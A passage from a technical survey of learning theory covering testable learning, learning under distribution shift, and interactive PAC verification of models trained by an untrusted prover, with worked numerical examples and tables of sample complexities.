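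Checking the whole distribution is not feasible either. Distinguishing the uniform distribution on strings of $n$ bits from all distributions that differ substantially from it takes on the order of $2^{n/2}$ examples, or about $10^{15}$ for $n = 100$. For the Gaussian, no finite number is enough, even in one dimension. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari, 2022) gives a short proof. If 100 million numbers are drawn from the Gaussian and every later input is chosen at random from that list, the distribution of inputs is as far from the Gaussian as possible, because all its probability is on finitely many points. Yet 1,000 draws from the list contain a repeat only 0.5 per cent of the time, and without a repeat they look exactly like 1,000 Gaussian draws.

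### Tester-learner pairs

The stored list would do a half-space learner no harm, since it gives nearly the same probability as the Gaussian to every half-space. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan therefore test only whether the distribution is good enough for the learner. Their tester $T$ for a learner $A$ has to meet two conditions:

- Composability: on every distribution of labelled examples that $T$ accepts with probability at least 1/4, $A$ returns a near-optimal model with probability at least $1-\delta$.
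- Completeness: if the inputs follow the assumed distribution, $T$ accepts with probability at least 3/4, whatever the labels are.

$A$ and $T$ form a tester-learner pair. The first condition rules out a tester that always accepts, and the second rules out one that always rejects. Repeating the test can replace 1/4 and 3/4 with stricter constants. The tester may accept inputs that are not Gaussian, and it may reject even when the model is good.

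Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, explain why the weaker goal needs so many fewer examples. Their tester only has to reject if some function in a fixed class has a noticeably different average under the unknown distribution than under the assumed one. If the class has VC dimension $d$, then by uniform convergence on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ examples are enough. For half-spaces with 100 coordinates and $\epsilon = 0.05$, this is, up to a constant factor, about 40,000. Bun and colleagues also prove that every tester-learner pair yields a test of this kind, and that such a test yields a tester-learner pair if the learner may also ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

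### Comparing moments

A moment is the average of a product of powers of the coordinates, such as $x_1^2 x_2^4$, and its degree is the sum of the exponents. Under the standard Gaussian, a moment is zero if any exponent is odd. Otherwise it is a product of one factor per exponent. Exponents of 2, 4 and 6 give factors of 1, 3 and 15, so the average of $x_1^2x_2^4$ is $1 \times 3 = 3$.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester first rejects if too many inputs have a very large coordinate, and otherwise discards the few that do. It then computes all moments of the sample up to some degree and rejects if any differs from its Gaussian value by more than a small tolerance. It does not use the labels. The learner finds the low-degree polynomial $p$ that minimises the average of $|p(x) - y|$ on the training data, and outputs 1 wherever $p$ exceeds a cut-off between 0 and 1.

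This learner is near-optimal if some low-degree polynomial is close, on average, to the best half-space $f$. The error of $f$ is the average of $|f(x) - y|$, so the average distance between the fitted polynomial $p$ and the labels is at most that error plus $\epsilon$. A random cut-off between 0 and 1 mislabels an example with probability at most $|p(x) - y|$, and the best cut-off has an average error no higher than a random one's.

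Matching moments guarantee that such a polynomial exists. For a vector $v$ of length 1, every power of $v \cdot x$ is a polynomial in the coordinates of $x$, so the moments determine its average. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan use this to show that large values of $v \cdot x$ are rare and that $v \cdot x$ falls in an interval of length $\epsilon$ with probability at most of order $\epsilon$. A half-space depends only on $v \cdot x$ and jumps once, at $\theta$. A polynomial can approximate this jump closely except right beside $\theta$ and far from the centre, where $v \cdot x$ seldom falls.

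Gollakota and colleagues found an argument that also works for other classes. A function $f$ has sandwiching polynomials $p_l$ and $p_u$ if $p_l(x) \le f(x) \le p_u(x)$ for every input $x$ and the average of $p_u - p_l$ under the assumed distribution is at most $\epsilon$. The distance $|p_u - f|$ is then at most $p_u - p_l$. If the moments of a new distribution match those of the assumed one, the average of $p_u - p_l$ stays small, so $p_u$ remains close to $f$ under the new distribution. The argument needs this bound because $|p_u - f|$ is not a polynomial, so moments alone do not determine its average.

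### A threshold on the line

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the assumed distribution is the standard Gaussian, and $f$ labels an input 1 exactly when it is at least 2. A Gaussian input gets the label 1 with probability 0.023.

Take $p_l = 0$ and

$$p_u(x) = \frac{(2x+1)^2}{25} = \frac{4x^2 + 4x + 1}{25},$$

which is never negative and is at least 1 from $x = 2$ onwards. If the inputs have mean 0 and average square 1, the average of $p_u$ is $5/25 = 0.20$. So under every distribution with these two moments, $f$ and $p_u$ differ by at most 0.20 on average, and $f$ labels at most 20 per cent of the inputs 1. The distribution in the second row of the table reaches this limit, nearly nine times the Gaussian share.

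| Distribution | Average $x^2$ | Average $x^3$ | Average $x^4$ | Average $x^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 1 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 with probability 0.2, −0.5 with probability 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 12.8 |
| 0 with probability 2/3, $\pm\sqrt3$ with probability 1/6 each | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The third moment gives this distribution away. A test of the first four moments also allows a better polynomial,

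$$p_u(x) = \frac{(3x^2+4x-1)^2}{361} = \frac{9x^4 + 24x^3 + 10x^2 - 8x + 1}{361},$$

whose average is $(27 + 10 + 1)/361 = 0.105$. The moments of a sample match only approximately. If each of the four is within 0.05 of its Gaussian value, the average of $p_u$ rises by at most $0.05 \times (9+24+10+8)/361 = 0.007$. Larger coefficients would increase this error, so the theorem of Gollakota and colleagues limits their size.

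A distribution can match the Gaussian's first four moments and still look very different from it. The one in the last row has two thirds of its probability on a single point, yet its moments match the Gaussian's up to degree 5. Its average of $x^6$ is 9, compared with 15 for the Gaussian. With 10,000 examples, the standard error of this average is about 1 for the Gaussian and 0.13 for the three-point distribution, so the two are easy to tell apart.

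The required degree grows quickly as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester uses moments up to degree $\ln^4(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon^4$, which is about 281,000 for $\epsilon = 0.1$. Gollakota and colleagues reduced this degree to $1/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Where testing is cheap and where it is costly

With this improvement, testing adds almost nothing to the known running time for half-spaces. For convex sets and monotone functions it adds a great deal. (A function on bit strings is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 in the input never changes the label from 1 to 0.)

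| Class | Assumed distribution | Learner alone | Tester and learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces | Gaussian, or uniform on bit strings | $n^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ | $n^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | $n^{\tilde O(\sqrt n/\epsilon^4)}$ | at least $2^{\Omega(n)}$ |
| Monotone functions | Uniform on bit strings | $2^{\tilde O(\sqrt n/\epsilon^2)}$ | at least $2^{\Omega(n)}$ |

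Testing also costs little for functions of a constant number of half-spaces and, on uniform bit strings, for circuits of constant depth.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove the lower bound for convex sets with another stored list. They draw exponentially many points from the Gaussian and let each input be a random one of these points. A tester with far fewer examples cannot tell this distribution from the Gaussian, so by completeness it must accept. In high dimensions, we can remove a small fraction of the points so that no remaining point lies in the convex hull of the others. Then the convex hull of any subset of the remaining points contains none of the rest, so convex sets can label these points in every possible way. A learner that has seen only a few of them cannot predict the labels of the others, as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

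The number of examples depends on how well the class fits random labels. For $m$ inputs from the assumed distribution $D$ and independent random signs $\sigma_i = \pm1$, the Rademacher complexity is

$$\mathcal R_m(C, D) = \mathbb E\,\sup_{f \in C}\left|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i f(x_i)\right|,$$

with the labels written as $\pm1$. Gollakota and colleagues prove that a tester-learner pair needs at most $m + O(1/\epsilon^2)$ examples if $\mathcal R_m \le \epsilon/5$, and at least on the order of $\sqrt M$ if $\mathcal R_M \ge 5\epsilon$ and $M$ is at least of order $1/\epsilon^2$. Uniform convergence is therefore necessary for testable learning, whereas a learner that may simply assume the distribution can sometimes do without it.

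Even for half-spaces, the exponent $1/\epsilon^2$ means that high accuracy requires a lot of computation, and known hardness results suggest that this exponent is unavoidable for a near-optimal model. *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2023) therefore considers a weaker guarantee, which allows an error of some function of the best half-space's error, plus $\epsilon$. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) presents the first tester-learners for half-spaces that run in time polynomial in all parameters.

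Other work changes what the tester must accept or check. The universal tester-learners in *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (2023) must accept every distribution in a family. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) also tests assumptions about the labels, such as Massart noise, where each label flips with a probability that may depend on the input but stays below a fixed limit. It studies half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin, and *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) covers those with any boundary.

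### When deployment inputs differ from training inputs

A tester-learner pair still assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, drop this assumption. Their learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution $D$ and unlabelled inputs from a deployment distribution $D'$. It either rejects or returns a model. In the realisable setting, where one function $f$ in the class labels both data sets, two conditions must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$:

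- Soundness: if the learner returns a model, the model mislabels an input from $D'$ with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- Completeness: if $D'$ and $D$ give the same distribution of inputs, the learner does not reject.

The learner may assume that $D$ is, for example, Gaussian, but $D'$ can be any distribution. The learner has no labelled deployment data to validate on.

Thresholds on the numbers 1 to 1,000 show how such a learner can work. The six labelled examples in the first section are consistent with every threshold from 412 to 498, and these thresholds disagree only on inputs from 412 to 497. If at most 10 per cent of deployment inputs fall in this range, and some threshold labels both data sets correctly, each of these thresholds has an error of at most 10 per cent on deployment inputs. Under the even distribution, 8.6 per cent of inputs fall in the range, so a learner with a tolerance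 of 10 per cent accepts. If half the inputs are the number 430 and the rest are spread evenly, the share is 54.3 per cent and the learner rejects. The learner needs no new labels for either decision.

For half-spaces through the origin, this method is efficient when the training inputs are Gaussian. For general half-spaces it takes exponentially many examples, because a half-space that gives almost every Gaussian input the same label is too hard to locate. Klivans and colleagues treat that case separately, matching moments up to degree $O(\log(1/\epsilon))$ to certify that nearly all deployment inputs also get the common label, so the constant function is good enough. The whole algorithm runs in time $n^{O(\log(1/\epsilon))}$. But for convex sets and monotone functions, any such learner needs time $2^{\Omega(n)}$, even without label noise.

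*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the definition to numerical predictions. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm that requires conditions only on the training distribution. The algorithm is for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, whereas networks in current use have many layers.

### Discrepancy testing

Research on distribution shift has long measured the difference between $D$ and $D'$ by how much it changes the disagreement between functions in the class:

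$$\mathrm{disc}(D, D') = \sup_{f_1, f_2 \in C}\left|\Pr_D[f_1(x) \ne f_2(x)] - \Pr_{D'}[f_1(x) \ne f_2(x)]\right|.$$

Let $f^*$ be the function in $C$ with the smallest sum of training and deployment error, and call this sum $\lambda$. For any model $h$ in $C$,

$$L_{D'}(h) \le \Pr_{D'}[h \ne f^*] + L_{D'}(f^*) \le \Pr_D[h \ne f^*] + \mathrm{disc}(D,D') + L_{D'}(f^*) \le L_D(h) + \lambda + \mathrm{disc}(D, D').$$

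The discrepancy does not involve labels, but the known algorithms for computing it take exponential time even for half-spaces. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) observe in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* that the proof uses only pairs of functions that include the trained model $h$, so they fix $h$ and compare it only with functions that could still be the target.

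For classes with sandwiching polynomials, their test compares the averages of $\chi(x)$ and $h(x)\chi(x)$ on training and deployment inputs, for every low-degree product $\chi$ of coordinates. These averages are enough because

$$\Pr[h \ne f] = \mathbb E[h(1-f) + (1-h)f] \le \mathbb E[h(1-p_l) + (1-h)p_u],$$

and the right-hand side is a combination of them. If they match, $h$ and $f$ disagree on deployment inputs hardly more often than on training inputs.

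The test is simpler for intersections of half-spaces with Gaussian training inputs. It checks that deployment inputs do not cluster near the trained model's boundary. This takes polynomial time and can accept even distributions with heavy tails or several peaks. Training and testing are separate steps, so a user with little computing power could test a model that someone else trained.

### What remains assumed about the labels

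A learner cannot detect a change in the labelling rule from unlabelled inputs. Suppose the input distribution stays the same in deployment but every label is reversed. By completeness, the learner must accept, even though a model that was perfect in training is now always wrong. The sum $\lambda$ is 1 here, because every function's deployment error is 1 minus its training error. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid an error proportional to $\lambda$ in the worst case. Users generally cannot estimate $\lambda$ without labels from deployment, so they must assume that one function in the class fits both data sets well.

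Earlier guarantees also added the lowest training error in the class, $L^*$, to $\lambda$. Without any shift, $\lambda$ equals $2L^*$, so the guarantee was $3L^* + \epsilon$, or 30 per cent plus $\epsilon$ when the best function is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the extra term by training the model to make

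$$\sup_{f \in C}\left(\Pr_{D'}[h(x) \ne f(x)] - L_D(f)\right)$$

small. Applying the first inequality in the derivation above to $f^*$ shows that the deployment error is at most this quantity plus $\lambda$. The quantity itself involves no deployment labels. Stavropoulos also uses it to show that learning half-spaces under shift takes time $n^{\Omega(1/\epsilon)}$ for a broad family of algorithms that work with estimated averages.

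### Rejecting single inputs

Rejecting a whole deployment set is wasteful if only some of its inputs are unusual. In an alternative called PQ learning, the learner returns a model and a selector that decides which inputs the model should label. The selector must reject at most a small share of training inputs, and inputs from $D'$ must rarely be both accepted and mislabelled.

In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that the two tasks are computationally equivalent if the learner assumes nothing about the training or deployment distribution. A learner that rejects a deployment set has detected a difference between the two distributions. The proof amplifies this difference and divides the inputs into regions where the learner accepts and regions that belong almost entirely to one distribution. The selector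 rejects the regions that consist almost entirely of deployment inputs. Therefore, without assumptions about the training distribution, learning half-spaces under shift is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas, a long-standing open problem. This difficulty disappears if, before seeing the deployment set, the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses.

Assumptions on the training distribution have made selectors much faster. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) starts with an example in which training inputs are spread evenly over $[-1,1]$, deployment inputs are spread evenly over $[0,1]$, and the model outputs 1 on inputs of at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The model's average output is 1/2 in training and 1 in deployment, so a test for equal averages fails even though every deployment input lies in the training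 range. The paper's procedure therefore requires only that a polynomial's deployment average not exceed its training average by more than a fixed factor. Whenever a polynomial violates this, the procedure rejects the inputs where the polynomial is large and repeats the check. For DNF formulas with $s$ terms and uniform training inputs, this reduces the running time from $n^{\tilde O(\sqrt s)}$ to $n^{O(\log^2 s)}$, for constant error and rejection rates.

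Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Testing*, apply the same idea to testers that query a function to find out whether it has some property. Their testers accept, reject or abstain, and may abstain only if the inputs do not follow the assumed distribution. Such a tester can check whether a function is a conjunction using a number of queries that depends only on $\epsilon$, whereas a tester that cannot abstain needs on the order of $n^{1/3}$. The gain is smaller for monotonicity. About $\sqrt n$ queries are enough if the inputs are known to be uniform, but a tester that must also detect non-uniform inputs needs at least $2^{\tilde\Omega(n^{1/4})}$.

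### From theorems to real data

Running these tests exactly as the proofs require would often be impractical. With 100 coordinates, there are about 4.6 million moments of degree up to 4. At that degree, the tolerance in Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester would be $5 \times 10^{-9}$, and estimating even one average that precisely takes about $4 \times 10^{16}$ examples if the quantity has a standard deviation of 1. A user could check only a few moments, with a looser tolerance. A large difference would still be a useful warning, but the proofs' guarantee would no longer apply to data that passed.

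*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a different method on real tabular data, including the twelve TableShift data sets. The method separates changes in the population from changes in how a system produces the model's input features, then applies both to labelled reference data to estimate the model's current performance. In controlled experiments, separating the two kinds of change generally made the estimates more accurate.

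## Verifying a model supplied by an untrusted trainer

A customer pays a company to train a model, and the model is wrong on 15 per cent of a holdout set. The company says that no function in the class does much better. The customer cannot check this claim from the measured error alone, because 15 per cent may be excellent or very poor for the class, as in the example of Goldwasser and colleagues. The customer could find out by learning a model from scratch, but hired the company to avoid that.

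The customer needs evidence about how the model compares with the rest of the class. Asking for the training data does not help much, since the company could have filtered or invented it. A cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training program is not enough, because a correct run on poor data still produces a poor model. In the theory of Goldwasser and colleagues, the company is the prover, and the customer, who has less data, is the verifier.

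### Why the realisable case is easy

If some function in the class makes no errors, a near-optimal model is one with a true error of at most $\epsilon$, and the verifier can test for that directly. Whatever the class, a model with a true error above 0.05 has less than a 1 per cent chance of classifying 90 random examples correctly. Learning to the same error and confidence takes at least about 625,000 examples for a class of VC dimension one million, by the lower bound Hanneke states. The number of tests stays at 90 however large the VC dimension is, so there is no limit to how many examples the verifier can save.

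In the agnostic setting, the verifier has to check that

$$L_D(h) \le L^* + \epsilon,$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest true error in the class. A holdout set gives a good estimate of the left-hand side, by Hoeffding's inequality. The right-hand side depends on every function in the class. A prover can show that $L^*$ is low by presenting one function with a low error. But the seller of a 15 per cent model has to show that $L^*$ is high, which means that every function in the class makes many mistakes.

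### Completeness and soundness

In PAC verification, the prover and the verifier each have their own random examples from $D$ and exchange messages. At the end, the verifier either returns a model or rejects. A protocol has to meet two conditions for every distribution $D$:

- Completeness: if the prover follows the protocol, the verifier returns a near-optimal model with probability at least $1-\delta$.
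- Soundness: whatever the prover does, the probability that the verifier returns a model that is not near-optimal is at most $\delta$.

Soundness must hold even against a prover who knows $D$ exactly and has unlimited computing power, but the prover must not know which examples the verifier drew. If the verifier checked claims on a public data set, a dishonest prover could tailor the claims to that data set.

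A verifier can meet both conditions by ignoring the prover and learning a model itself, so a protocol is useful only if the verifier needs less data than a learner, or data that is easier to obtain. Goldwasser and colleagues also require the honest prover to be efficient. Some of their protocols give the weaker guarantee that the error is at most $2L^* + \epsilon$.

### A certificate of loss for thresholds

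For thresholds, the prover can show that $L^*$ is high with just two numbers $a \le b$. Let $A$ be the event that an example has an input below $a$ and the label 1, and $B$ the event that it has an input of at least $b$ and the label 0. Consider any threshold function $h_t$:

- If $t \ge a$, then $h_t$ labels every input below $a$ as 0, so it is wrong on all of $A$.
- If $t < a$, then $h_t$ labels every input from $b$ upwards as 1, so it is wrong on all of $B$.

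If $A$ and $B$ each have probability at least $\ell$, then every threshold has an error of at least $\ell$. Goldwasser and colleagues call the pair $(a, b)$ a certificate of loss. The verifier only has to estimate these two probabilities, however many thresholds there are.

In the noisy example from the first section, the inputs 1 to 1,000 are equally likely and noise flips each label of $h_{450}$ with probability 0.1. The best threshold has an error of 0.1. With $a = b = 461$, event $A$ has probability 0.0548 and event $B$ has probability 0.0540, so the certificate proves that no threshold has an error below 0.054. No other pair gives a higher bound, so the best bound from this kind of certificate is only about half of the true $L^*$.

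A certificate for at least half of $L^*$ always exists if the inputs are spread continuously. The best threshold $t$ makes two kinds of mistake, on inputs below $t$ with the label 1 and on inputs from $t$ upwards with the label 0, and their probabilities add up to $L^*$. If both equal $L^*/2$, then $a = b = t$ is the certificate. Otherwise, suppose the first kind is more common. We lower $a$ and $b$ together from $t$ until the probability of an input below $a$ with the label 1 is $L^*/2$. Between $a$ and $t$, the label 0 must be at least as common as the label 1, because otherwise $h_a$ would be better than $h_t$. The probability of the second kind therefore rises by at least as much as that of the first falls, so it also reaches $L^*/2$. The other case is symmetric. The factor of two can be unavoidable. If the labels are fair coin flips, $L^*$ is 0.5, and no certificate proves more than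 0.25.

The protocol consists of one message, in which the prover sends a model, the pair $(a, b)$ and the value $\ell$. The verifier checks the two probabilities and accepts if the model's measured error is at most slightly more than $2\ell$. For example, a threshold with an error of 15 per cent would pass with a certificate for $\ell$ = 7.5 per cent, and the customer would then know that the best threshold has an error of at least 7.5 per cent, half that of the supplied model.

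For a single threshold, however, the verifier in this protocol needs about as many examples as it would take to learn a threshold.

### Many thresholds at once

Verification can take fewer random samples than learning when the class has many independent parts. Goldwasser and colleagues divide a line into $d$ segments and let each function have its own threshold in each segment, which gives a class of VC dimension $d$. A certificate for this class consists of one pair $(a_i, b_i)$ for each segment and the claimed probabilities of the events $A_i$ and $B_i$.

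The verifier already has the prover's figures for these probabilities and only needs to check whether they are right as a whole. This is identity testing, which takes on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples, whereas estimating all of the probabilities separately would take on the order of $d$.

In the simplest case, the prover claims that an example is equally likely to fall into any of $k$ cells. The verifier counts the pairs of its own examples that share a cell. If the claim is true, each pair shares a cell with probability $1/k$. If the true distribution is at total variation distance $\gamma$ from the claimed one, the probability is at least $(1 + 4\gamma^2)/k$. With $k = 10{,}000$ and 2,000 examples, the verifier should see about 200 such pairs, give or take 14, if the claim is true, and at least 250 on average if $\gamma = 0.25$. The 2,000 examples leave more than 8,000 cells empty, so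 the verifier could not have estimated most of the cell probabilities directly.

One objection is that the saving might come from the factor of two in the verifier's guarantee, which is only $2L^* + \epsilon$. Another is that the verifier might not need the prover, because it could estimate $L^*$ directly. The second idea comes from property testing, the study of algorithms that decide from a few samples or queries whether an object has a property or is far from having it. Here the tester would have to distinguish a low $L^*$ from a high one without the prover's help.

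Goldwasser and colleagues rule out both explanations with one construction. It uses an unknown distribution on the numbers 1 to $d$ in which every number that can occur has probability at least $1/d$. Half of the examples have the label 1 and lie in the left part of a segment whose number is drawn from this distribution. The other half have the label 0 and are spread evenly over the right parts of all the segments. In any segment whose number can occur, a threshold must get one of the two labels wrong, which adds at least $1/(2d)$ to its error. $L^*$ is therefore proportional to how many numbers can occur. Estimating this count takes on the order of $d/\log d$ samples, because a smaller sample does not reveal how many of the possible numbers are missing from it. So estimating $L^*$ without a prover takes nearly $d$ examples, and so does learning with the guarantee $2L^* + \epsilon$.

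### Verifying unions of intervals

In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2026) remove the factor of two. Their class consists of all functions on $[0,1]$ that equal 1 on a union of $d$ intervals and 0 elsewhere. The prover sends a summary of the distribution instead of a model, and the verifier computes the model from the summary.

1. The prover divides $[0,1]$ into $k = 12d/\epsilon$ cells, each with the same number of the prover's examples.
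2. For each cell, the prover sends its endpoints and two numbers, the share of all examples that fall in the cell with the label 0 and the share that fall in it with the label 1.
3. The verifier rejects if the two numbers for any cell do not add up to $1/k$.
4. The verifier sorts its own examples by cell and label and runs an identity test, which rejects if the summary is at total variation distance more than $\epsilon/6$ from the truth.
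5. If the summary passes, the verifier treats each cell as a single point, computes the union of $d$ intervals with the lowest error on the summary, and returns it.

The summary does not record where in a cell an example lies. This matters only for cells that contain an endpoint of one of the $d$ intervals, because every other cell lies entirely inside or entirely outside the union. There are at most $2d$ endpoints, and by the prover's figures their cells have a total probability of at most $2d/k = \epsilon/6$. The true probability can be higher by up to another $\epsilon/6$, the largest inaccuracy the test allows. The same inaccuracy can also shift the measured error by up to $\epsilon/6$. For every union of $d$ intervals, the error on the summary is therefore within $\epsilon/2$ of the true error, so the union with the lowest error on the summary has a true error within $\epsilon$ of the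 best union's.

For this class, the customer can also answer the original question by comparing the 15 per cent with the lowest error on the summary, which estimates $L^*$ to within $\epsilon/2$.

The number of examples the verifier needs grows as $\sqrt d$, compared with $d$ for learning. The honest prover needs on the order of $d^2$ examples, because an identity test is guaranteed to accept a summary only if it is almost exactly right. For $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the summary has 24,000 numbers and must be within a total variation distance of about 0.0001 of the truth.

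Mutreja and Shafer do not specify the constants. Setting them all to 1 and ignoring $\delta$ gives a rough idea of the sizes for $\epsilon = 0.1$:

| Number of intervals $d$ | Learning without help | Verifier | Honest prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 560,000 | $2 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 200 million | 56 million | $2 \times 10^{20}$ |

On these figures, the verifier saves data only when $d$ is above about 78,000. Below that, the customer would do better to learn a model directly. Even above it, no company could collect the examples that the honest prover needs, so the result is important for its rate of growth but can't yet be sold as a service.

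### How much verification can save

Mutreja and Shafer also prove that no class allows more than a quadratic saving. For every class of VC dimension $d$, the verifier needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\epsilon^2}$$

examples, even if the prover knows the distribution exactly and the verifier may return functions outside the class. Before this result, it was conceivable that some classes needed only about $\log d$.

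The proof compares two cases, both with $d$ equally likely inputs that the class shatters. In the first, the labels are fair coin flips, so every function has an error of 1/2. In the second, the labels agree with some function in the class slightly more than half the time, so that its error is $1/2 - 4\epsilon$. With few examples, hardly any input occurs twice, and a single label for an input looks like a coin flip in both cases. A theorem of Liam Paninski implies that telling the cases apart takes on the order of $\sqrt d/\epsilon^2$ examples.

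A protocol whose verifier needs fewer examples would also reduce the number of examples needed to tell coin-flip labels from labels that lean towards a function. We give the verifier the real examples and simulate an honest prover that has coin-flip labels. If the real labels are also coin flips, the verifier will probably accept a model, whose error will be 1/2. If the real labels lean towards a function, soundness requires the verifier to reject or return a model with an error of at most $1/2 - 3\epsilon$. A small additional test of any returned model shows which case holds.

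With the constants from the proof, the lower bound is $(0.005\sqrt d - 3)/\epsilon^2$. This is positive only when $d$ is above 360,000, so for classes with smaller $d$ the proof does not rule out any protocol.

For some classes, verifying a model saves almost no examples compared with learning one. Goldwasser and colleagues construct such a class from $2d^2$ inputs and a random collection of functions, each of which labels exactly half of the inputs 1. Learning this class takes on the order of $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, and a verifier that may return only functions from the class also needs at least on the order of $d$.

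To see why, suppose that every example has the label 1 and that the inputs are spread evenly over the half where a hidden function $f$ is 1, so $f$ makes no errors. With fewer than about $d$ examples, the verifier sees almost no repeats, so its data look the same as if the inputs were spread evenly over the whole set. A dishonest prover can behave as an honest one would in that second case, where every function has an error of 1/2 and the verifier has to accept one. The verifier's examples also fit many other functions in the class, and any two of these typically share only about half of their 1s, so the accepted model cannot be good for all of them.

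Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for proper verifiers, but Mutreja and Shafer think it likely that some classes are equally hard for every verifier. If so, the VC dimension would not determine how hard verification is, and nobody knows which quantity does.

The table leaves out logarithms and the dependence on $\epsilon$ and $\delta$.

| Class | Guaranteed error | Learning | Verifier | Honest prover |
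|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold in each of $d$ segments | $2L^* + \epsilon$ | $d$ | $\sqrt d$ | $d^3$ |
| Unions of $d$ intervals | $L^* + \epsilon$ | $d$ | $\sqrt d$ | $d^2$ |
| Random functions with equally many 0s and 1s | $L^* + \epsilon$ | $d$ | at least $d$ | not applicable |

### When the prover has a better kind of data

In another protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover can ask for the label of any input it chooses, perhaps by running an experiment, while the verifier has only random examples. The inputs in these examples are uniformly random strings of $n$ bits, and a fixed function $f$ labels each input $1$ or $-1$.

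Every such function is a weighted sum of parities,

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S)\,(-1)^{\sum_{i \in S} x_i},$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of bit positions. The numbers $\hat f(S)$ are the Fourier coefficients, and a function is Fourier-sparse if only a few of them differ from zero. Small decision trees are an example. The class in this protocol contains all functions with at most $t$ non-zero coefficients, and $f$ itself need not belong to it.

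Estimating one coefficient is easy, because $\hat f(S)$ is the average of the label times the parity. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 random examples are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. But for $n = 100$ there are about $10^{30}$ coefficients, and finding the large ones from random examples alone is probably infeasible. This is the problem of learning parities with noise, which cryptographers assume to be hard. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the large coefficients quickly if it can choose which inputs are labelled.

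The verifier runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm itself to find the large coefficients, because a prover asked to list them could leave some out. Extra entries in such a list would do no harm, since the verifier can estimate each coefficient and discard the small ones. The verifier sends the algorithm's queries to the prover, hiding among them inputs whose labels it already knows.

In each round, the verifier takes a few of its random examples and flips one randomly chosen bit position in all of them. It then forms all sums of the resulting strings (modulo 2) and asks the prover to label every string that differs from one of these sums in a single bit. These strings include the verifier's original examples, but the prover cannot tell which ones they are. The verifier rejects if the prover gives a wrong label for any example whose label it already knows. A prover who rarely lies may go undetected,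 but the algorithm decides each bit by majority vote, so a few wrong answers do not change its output.

A prover who lies often enough to matter may still pass a single round. If the verifier wants all coefficients of at least $\tau$, each round catches such a prover with probability at least $\tau/(4n)$. For $\tau = 0.1$ and $n = 100$, this bound is 1 in 4,000. With these values and $\delta = 0.05$, the protocol has 17,293 rounds. The verifier uses about 450,000 random examples, and the prover answers about $10^{14}$ queries.

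### Protocols that do not depend on the number of inputs

In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) reduce the number of examples the verifier needs, so that it no longer depends on $n$ but only on the number of large coefficients sought and the accuracy required.

Their verifier first divides the coefficients at random into groups. There are few enough groups to examine one by one, but enough that each probably contains at most one large coefficient. The verifier then estimates the largest coefficient in each group by taking the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers. Fourth powers work better than squares because they suppress small coefficients. For example, the squares of ten thousand coefficients of 0.01 add up to 1, the same as the square of a single coefficient of 1. Their fourth powers add up to only 0.0001, which gives an estimate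 of 0.1.

The verifier now knows roughly how large the largest coefficient in each group is, but not which parity it belongs to. The prover supplies the parities. The verifier estimates each one's coefficient and rejects if any is clearly smaller than the largest in its group.

The verifier described so far has to choose some inputs. Gur and colleagues convert it into one that uses only random examples. If the verifier needs $Q$ labels, it places one random example with a known label at a random position among the queries and sends them all to the prover. Each query on its own is uniformly random, so the prover cannot tell which one has the known label. A prover who lies about even one query is caught with probability at least $1/Q$, and repeating the test on the order of $Q$ times makes detection likely. The conversion works only if the verifier can fix all its queries in advance and build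 the others around the known example.

The same conversion gives protocols for two other classes:

- Juntas, functions that depend on only $k$ of the $n$ bits. The honest prover needs a number of examples that grows with $\log n$, while the verifier needs about $2^k$ times a polynomial in $k/\epsilon$, whether there are a hundred bits or a billion.
- Circuits of constant depth with "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or" gates. Learning them from random examples alone is a long-standing open problem even in the realisable setting. The verifier needs a number of examples that grows slightly faster than any polynomial, and its error may exceed $L^*$ by a factor that is polynomial in $\log n$.

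Gur and colleagues also show that if the honest prover has unlimited computing power, the verifier can check any class under any input distribution with on the order of $1/\epsilon$ labelled examples. The verifier does this by delegating an exhaustive search for the function with the lowest training error. Gur and colleagues conclude that the verification model becomes trivial without a limit on the prover's computing power. This is consistent with the lower bound of $\sqrt d/\epsilon^2$, whose proof uses partly random labels. They instead assume that a fixed function determines every label, so the verifier can catch a prover who gives a wrong one.

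### Matching a named algorithm

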